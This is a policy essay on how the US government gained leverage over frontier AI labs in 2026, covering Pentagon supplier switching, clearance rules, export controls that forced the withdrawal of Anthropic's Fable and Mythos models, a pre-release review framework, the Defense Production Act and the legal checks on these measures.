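The eight agreements provide fewer than eight replacements for Claude. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are on the list largely as suppliers of infrastructure, and only OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, are or contain leading American frontier labs. Signing an agreement is also only the first step toward deployment. ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work, on August 31, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Grok was added the same day,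 joining Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

Michael said that military users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. He had ordered the switch, so he had a strong reason to call it a success. Another official told Vincent anonymously that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official mainly blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, which could not run agents or read email, so the comparison is weak evidence about which model is best.

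Approved substitutes greatly weaken any single lab's bargaining position, because the Pentagon has far less reason to accept the lab's conditions to keep its AI model. Suppose a model is worth $100 million a month to the Pentagon, and installing a replacement takes seven months. If no other model is ready, losing this one costs the Pentagon $700 million. If a rival that is 90% as useful is already running, the loss is $10 million a month, or $70 million over seven months.

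Anthropic was in its strongest position before the dispute, when replacing Claude would take months, but it still lost its place as a supplier. The Pentagon was willing to switch, partly because it could keep using Claude while it looked for a replacement, which limits any supplier's leverage. Anthropic had offered to help with the move to another supplier, so it never tested how much the Pentagon would have conceded to avoid a sudden cutoff.

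The Pentagon could again become dependent on one lab. OpenAI's engineers are helping the military build the company's models into daily work, which may make OpenAI as hard to remove as Anthropic was. The Pentagon can limit this dependence by running several models on the same tasks, as Michael says he wants to do, but it has to pay for the duplication.

### A clearance that a lab needs in order to operate

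The eight companies sought approval because they wanted military work. If one of them loses its approval, it can still sell to everyone else. If a lab needed clearances to train models or employ researchers, losing them would stop its commercial business too, just as broadcasters cannot transmit without a license.

Cheng and Katzke listed compulsory clearances for key researchers as one lever of soft nationalization, but did not recommend them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that labs would eventually need clearances, strict vetting and secure government-style offices to keep their secrets from China. He argued that they could achieve this only with the government's help.

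Most recent proposals would require less. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says governments should require frontier developers to secure the systems they control. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have federal agencies sort models into hazard levels, as they do nuclear facilities, and set the safeguards for each level. Independent examiners inside the companies would check compliance. In early December six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). None of these plans makes cleared staff a general condition for training a model.

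The NSA's proposals for encryption research come closest to making the labs dependent in this way. According to *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on a Reuters report with two unnamed sources, the agency is considering whether to require clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography. It might also limit how far commercial users can search encryption methods for flaws, and claim a first look at important discoveries. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal rules or who would enforce them.

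The same sources said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's had nearly stopped in November. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compares the arrangement in some ways to a secret regulatory regime. The NSA denied that it was slowing advances in technology.

The pause shows that a lab with almost no government revenue may still do what an agency asks. It doesn't show that the NSA forced the labs to stop. The labs had told the agency that their models could plausibly break encryption, which protects their own systems and their customers' bank accounts, so they may have wanted to pause anyway. In Emerson's terms, the NSA may have had little resistance to overcome. Its power over the labs would be better tested if one wanted to resume the work and the NSA said no.

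Even a binding rule on cryptography would affect only a small part of a lab's business. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, 400 of them non-citizens, and 20 people working on cryptography. If the cryptography team has the same mix as the whole lab, a clearance rule for their work would affect about eight non-citizens, who could move to other projects. A rule for all research would affect all 400, and under the present system very few of them could get even limited access, however much commercial revenue the lab had.

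The government could write a milder rule than a citizenship test. Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* that labs can protect national security through vetting based on individual risk while still recruiting the best researchers from abroad. This approach would do much less damage. How much power it gave officials would depend on whether the lab or the government made the final decision about each person.

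A general clearance rule would also need a new legal basis. Facility clearances give companies access to government secrets, and the government can ordinarily classify only information it owns, controls or has had produced for it. A lab's own research for commercial customers usually doesn't qualify. The main precedent for going further is the Atomic Energy Act, which makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even without a government contract. Extending that rule to AI would probably take an act of Congress and would face free speech challenges, since so much AI research is already public.

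The clearance system's checks on foreign ownership have historically applied to classified contracts, according to Venable's *Foreign-Owned Defense Firms Take Note* (2026). A rule the Pentagon proposed in May (Federal Register, 2026) would extend them to unclassified defense contracts worth more than $5 million. Contracts for commercial products would be exempt unless a designated official found a security risk. The rule could make selling to the Pentagon more burdensome for a lab with foreign investors, but the lab could still avoid the checks by turning down the contract.

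If Congress did require clearances for all frontier research, much would depend on how officials used their discretion. A published security standard that applied equally to every lab would be expensive, but it would give officials little opportunity to punish one company. Decisions about whom to clear would give them more. The Navy could get Greene fired because his employer needed Navy contracts. Under a compulsory rule, an agency could force a lab to replace its chief executive by refusing to clear him, even if the government bought nothing from the lab.

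## Could export controls and release rules take the place of money?

Export controls and release rules already give the US government power over the labs' income that its contracts do not. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic withdrew them from all its customers, including Americans, for almost three weeks. Canceling every government contract would cost Anthropic less than 1% of its sales, while an export order could in principle stop it from selling any of its models. The legal basis for such orders is questionable, but the June order worked before most lawsuits could have stopped it.

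### An export order that reached everyone

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On June 12, the company received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a license to give any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

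Officials acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic said the technique exposed only minor software flaws, and later reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Both the American and British governments had reviewed Fable before its release, according to CEPA, a foreign policy think tank.

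An export rule can apply inside the United States because giving controlled technology to a foreign national there may count as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export." Citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign, so Anthropic could legally have kept serving most Americans. But it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), and the order took effect immediately.

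Suppose a lab has 100 million users in the United States, 5 million of them foreign nationals. A check that identifies 99% of the foreign nationals would still miss 50,000. The law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* notes that violating the order could bring criminal penalties. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone but kept selling its older models.

### Did Commerce have the authority?

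Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for a particular kind of export. The requirement starts at once, without the public notice and comments that a new regulation normally needs. The department has sent such letters fairly often to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but it had never sent one this broad.

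The letter's first legal ground was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Its second was a regulation meant to keep products from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. That regulation is an odd basis for an order that also covered Canadians and Anthropic's own researchers.

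The Commerce Department also had to treat use of a model as an export. A customer who sends Fable a question receives an answer but not the model's weights, the billions of numbers needed to run a copy. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

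The government's best reply is that users can extract some of a model's capabilities through distillation, in which a rival asks the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares distillation to reconstructing a program's readable source code from its machine code. A skilled programmer can sometimes do this, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude machine code. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make access to a program an export, the possibility of distillation may not make access to a model an export either.

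Rozenshtein also suggests that some answers could themselves be controlled technology, for example if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and named no such answers. Rozenshtein called the legal basis "plausible" on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The *Harvard Law Review* essay, written with access to the text, called that basis "novel and uncertain". Commerce would have a much stronger case if it restricted only the weights. That would barely affect customers, but it could shut a lab's foreign researchers out of their own work.

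### What Anthropic agreed to

On June 26, Commerce let Anthropic's foreign employees and a group of approved partners use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*.

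Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. By its own account, this stopped the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company made four broader commitments as well:

- to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, for testing before a broad release;
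- to tell officials quickly about serious ways around those safeguards, and to share new defenses;
- to assign staff and a "significant compute allocation" to joint work with the government;
- to help develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic was already doing some of this work before the order, and it supports outside testing in principle. But the third commitment reverses the usual relationship between a contractor and its customer, because Anthropic promised to give the government computing power and staff instead of selling them.

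None of the four commitments involves autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, the subjects of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. If officials wanted to use the export order to win that dispute, there is no sign in the published terms that they succeeded.

### How much of a lab's income can an order reach?

Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $127 million a day. Its executives had valued its Defense Department contracts at more than $150 million a year, which is little more than one day's sales. If the June order had covered every Claude model for the same 19 days and cut revenue from them to zero, Anthropic would have lost about $2.4 billion, or 16 years of income from those contracts.

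The actual order cost far less because it covered two models that had been out for only three days, and customers could go back to older ones. The cost of a longer order would depend on which customers lose access and how many switch to another company. Suppose a lab sells $80 billion a year, with 40% of sales coming from its newest model and 40% of all sales going to foreigners.

| What the government stops | Customers who leave | Annual loss | Share of sales |
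|---|---|---|---|
| Government contracts | all government customers | $0.8 billion | 1% |
| Newest model, foreigners only | a quarter of those affected | $3.2 billion | 4% |
| Newest model, everyone | a quarter of those affected | $8 billion | 10% |
| Newest model, everyone | half of those affected | $16 billion | 20% |
| All models, foreigners only | all of those affected | $32 billion | 40% |
| All models, everyone | all of those affected | $80 billion | 100% |

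The share of customers who leave would probably grow with time, because an older model is an adequate substitute for a few weeks but less so once rivals have released two better models.

A lab can reduce its exposure to export orders by building a dependable way to check nationality. The next order might then stop only its foreign sales and its foreign researchers' access, and Commerce could exempt the researchers, as it did in the second letter. Commercial revenue helps a lab get through a short ban, but it can't replace a license, and a lab with more foreign customers has more to lose from an export order.

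### The voluntary framework

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a gentler process. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

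The order's text sets no deadline for public release, as Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out, although many news accounts described the process as a 30-day review before public release. Under one clause, nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory license for developing or releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) therefore describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing, and warns that it will leave gaps if big developers decline to take part.

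OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone in late June. Two White House offices asked it to start with a small group of approved partners, the first time the government had made such a request before an American model's launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On June 26, OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies. Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). News reports on July 8 said the administration had cleared a broad launch.

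The delay was short, and OpenAI kept selling its older models. But the company said it didn't believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

The administration finished its detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. Only participating companies may see it, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Officials later declined to release key documents despite an agreement reached in a public records lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

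### Is this licensing by another name?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare. Conner also asks which models it covers and whether labs may still share models with foreign governments. Conner had already explained the reasoning in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it. Conner argues that these steps together amount to a license, though no single one does. OpenAI formally volunteered, but it did so two weeks after watching the government force a competitor's models off the market.

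Some people on the right agree. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, takes the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof that Trump's executive order would create an involuntary approval system. Its author had already made that argument by the time Trump signed the order.

The best reply is that a licensing law makes it an offense to sell without official approval, while a lab that skips the June framework's review and releases its model breaks no law. To stop the lab, the government must find some other authority, explain itself if someone sues, and accept the political consequences. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, and it had reasons besides fear. Its managers may have shared the security concerns, and the company was then negotiating for the Ohio data center site, where officials control the electricity. Conner concedes that the action against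 Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

The reply is right about the law, but labs still depend on the government. A lab's managers have to consider what officials might do if the lab refuses a request, and the June letter took effect within hours. The White House had already got its way informally over an earlier version of Mythos. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* says that Anthropic could in theory have ignored that request, and that the government's leverage was the threat of a worse relationship.

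OpenAI's agreement shows that the labs will accept some control over releases, but not how much they would accept if they objected. We would know more if a major lab declined a review, released its model anyway and faced no retaliation.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the government make a company accept defense orders and fill them before its other work. A steel mill that has promised next month's output to a car maker may have to supply a shipyard first. The government pays for these orders. Later presidents used the act to increase supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic and to speed up production during the 2022 baby formula shortage, according to Courthouse News.

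For an AI lab, the nearest equivalent would be an order for computing time. Anthropic has little computing power to spare, so a large priority order would displace other sales. If the government took a tenth of the capacity that supports $81 billion in annual sales and paid the usual price, it would pay about $8 billion a year. The lab could not refuse the order, but Congress would have to provide the money.

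The act also lets officials demand information. In 2023 President Biden used this power to order developers to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the power remains in the law. Reporting is a small burden for a lab, but officials can use the reports to decide when to use their other powers.

Hegseth never carried out his February threat to use the act against Anthropic. The Center for American Progress argued that this threat contradicted his other one, to designate the company a supply chain risk, because using the act would have treated Claude as essential to the military.

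Whether the act could have forced Anthropic to comply depends on the exact demand, as Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains. The government could have asked for at least three different things:

1. **The existing product on its existing terms.** This is closest to an ordinary priority order, and the government's case would be strongest.
2. **The existing model without the contract's limits on use.** The government could say it wanted the same software with different paperwork. Anthropic could say that Claude without those limits was a product it had never sold. Commerce's rules for priority orders also let a supplier turn down a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale.
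3. **A retrained model that no longer refuses certain requests.** This looks much more like a new product. The government could point to the act's definition of "services", which includes developing critical technology, but courts often want clearer permission from Congress before they approve such a large new power.

The act has never been used to make a company supply a product it considers unsafe or to dictate its terms of service, according to an expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*. The third demand would therefore probably fail in court. It would also be hard to enforce. A factory owner who dislikes an order for steel can still be expected to produce ordinary steel, but retraining a model takes skilled researchers, and those who object could quit or do the work badly.

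### What could stop the government?

Courts can block an order that goes beyond the law. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorized it. Export controls are harder to challenge, because Congress exempted them from much of the law that ordinarily governs how courts review agency decisions. A challenger generally has to show that officials went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution.

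One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, challenged the controls in court on June 23, arguing among other things that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. The controls ended a week later. A lab that expects to win in court may still settle if it is losing customers every day. Suing also risks antagonizing officials whose approval the lab will need for its next model.

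The First Amendment provides another defense. In a 2000 case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court ruled that the amendment protects computer source code. Model weights are less obviously speech, since nobody can read them. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) treats the question as open but argues that any licensing system should include protections for speech. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate models with published weights.

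OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access to them, which looks more like a commercial service than publishing. A free speech claim would be much stronger if officials demanded changes to the opinions in a model's output before approving the model. Conner worries that the administration could do this in secret, and if a lab gave in quietly, no one could bring a case.

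The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. If officials took a copy of a lab's weights, the lab would have a good claim, because the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property. If the government instead banned the lab from selling a model, courts would usually weigh how much the lab lost, what it could reasonably have expected and what kind of action the government took. They often rule against the owner in such cases. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A lab that lost 19 days of sales would have little chance of compensation. Takings law therefore protects a lab best against seizure, which the government has little reason to attempt while milder measures work.

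Political consequences may restrain officials more than the law does. RANE, a company that analyzes political risk, warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. A foreign bank that lost Fable overnight has a reason to choose a supplier that Washington can't cut off. The administration wants foreigners to buy American AI, and a long ban would undermine that goal, which may help explain why it restored Fable so quickly. In August several Democratic senators also sent a letter demanding answers about what had happened, though it didn't oblige officials to change course.

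These costs rise with the length of the ban and the number of people affected. They would do less to deter the government from briefly delaying one model, but even a short delay can hurt a lab if a rival launches first.

### Is a rule different from a customer?

Regulation doesn't always create the dependence that worries people about defense contractors. Boeing can't sell an airliner in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration certifies that it is safe. After two crashes, the agency grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, at enormous cost to the company. But the agency doesn't run Boeing the way the Pentagon ran its specialized suppliers in the 1960s. Its safety standards are public and also apply to Airbus. An official who offered to approve a plane if Boeing changed its position on an unrelated matter would be breaking the law.

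A customer has more freedom than a regulator. It can stop buying because it dislikes a supplier's politics, has found a cheaper rival or has changed its mind, though the law restricts federal agencies more than private buyers. In Emerson's terms, a lab may depend heavily on permission to sell, but an official who must grant it to anyone who meets the standard has little to bargain with. A general rule, such as a 30-day wait for every lab, also hurts rivals equally, so none loses its place to another.

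The June order had few of these protections. Commerce acted through a private letter to Anthropic alone and published no standard that the company could have met in advance. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar cyber abilities. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the wider pattern a "shadow AI policy" of intervening at particular companies without clear rules.

Some observers suspected that the export order was retaliation. Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof he had been right to drop the company. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the model's dangers were not the main reason for the order.

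A genuine security concern, perhaps made worse by bad relations, could also explain the government's actions. The complaint came from Amazon, which had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic and no obvious wish to see Anthropic's products banned. Two weeks later, OpenAI had to limit its own launch, although it was on much better terms with the administration. Officials also lifted the controls after Anthropic improved its safeguards, while the Pentagon dispute continued.

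But officials had the power to treat Anthropic differently whether or not they used it for revenge. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that if the government controls a lab's access to revenue, it can extract concessions that begin as reasonable safety measures and end as political control. AT&T's regulators had similar power over its telephone monopoly, but they exercised it mostly through public hearings on prices. A company facing a secret, flexible standard has more reason to please officials in everything it does, because it can't tell what they will count against it.

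### Would legislation help?

Amodei wants Congress to set rules. Just before the June order, he called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" that would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI and automated AI research (quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*). He also thought the government should be able to block a model if the tests found unacceptable risks, with protections against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic repeated this position the day the government directed it to suspend access to Fable, supporting a power to block unsafe models through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

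In November Amodei went further in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the labs. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause in AI development.

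Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes its own regulation to suit itself. The objection has some force, because a company with $81 billion in annualized revenue can afford tests and resident evaluators far more easily than a startup can. *Just Security* makes the related criticism that the voluntary framework, which officials designed with the leading developers, could turn those developers into privileged insiders.

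If Sacks is right, though, such a law would give the labs power over the government, the opposite of what writers on soft nationalization fear. A law could also have both effects, protecting the big labs from new competitors while making each more dependent on the agency that approves its training runs.

Amodei's plan would increase what the government can withhold. Blocking a release costs a lab sales, but the lab can still use and improve the model. Blocking training could leave it without a competitive product a year later. Whether the law would also increase officials' power over a particular lab depends on details such as who does the testing, how quickly officials must decide and whether a court can overrule them. A lab could be better off under a strict law with protections on these points than under the present arrangement, where officials can already stop a release without publishing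 a standard.

If the 90-day waiting period applied to all labs, they would stay in roughly their present order, although foreign competitors could gain. But if an official could waive it for one lab, the waiver would be very valuable, and the lab would have a strong reason to please that official.

### If the strongest models stay private

Everything so far assumes that the labs want to sell their best models to the public, but that may change. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, published by Axios in November, reported that many employees no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Mythos 5 already went only to selected partners, and the June executive order would let a model stay with the government and "trusted partners" indefinitely.

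The government would be an obvious customer for such a model. An intelligence agency can offer tighter security than an ordinary business, and it may want the same abilities that make the model too dangerous to sell to others. A presidential memorandum of June 5 directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

At first this would barely change the government's share of revenue, because the lab would still sell its older models. The lab would resemble General Electric during the Cold War in that respect. It would risk becoming dependent on the government later, if competitors caught up with the older models and pushed down their prices. Suppose commercial sales fell from $80 billion to $20 billion a year while the government paid $20 billion a year for the private model. The government would then supply half the lab's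 revenue, close to its share at McDonnell Douglas in 1991.

A lab has ways to avoid this. It could use the private model to build safer products for the public, or sell the model's results, such as a new drug or a tested piece of software, without selling access to the model. It could also sell to private partners. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were all partners in the Mythos program, so the government need not be the only outside customer.

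Sales to those partners would count as commercial revenue, but they might depend on the government as much as a defense contract does. Under the June framework, officials help choose the trusted partners and could press a lab to drop one. A lab could then report that 95% of its income came from private companies, all of which the government had approved.

The National Security Agency could soon be both regulator and customer for the most powerful AI models, as the Pentagon was for Cold War weapons. It already decides which ones count as covered frontier models, and it has reportedly used an earlier version of Mythos.
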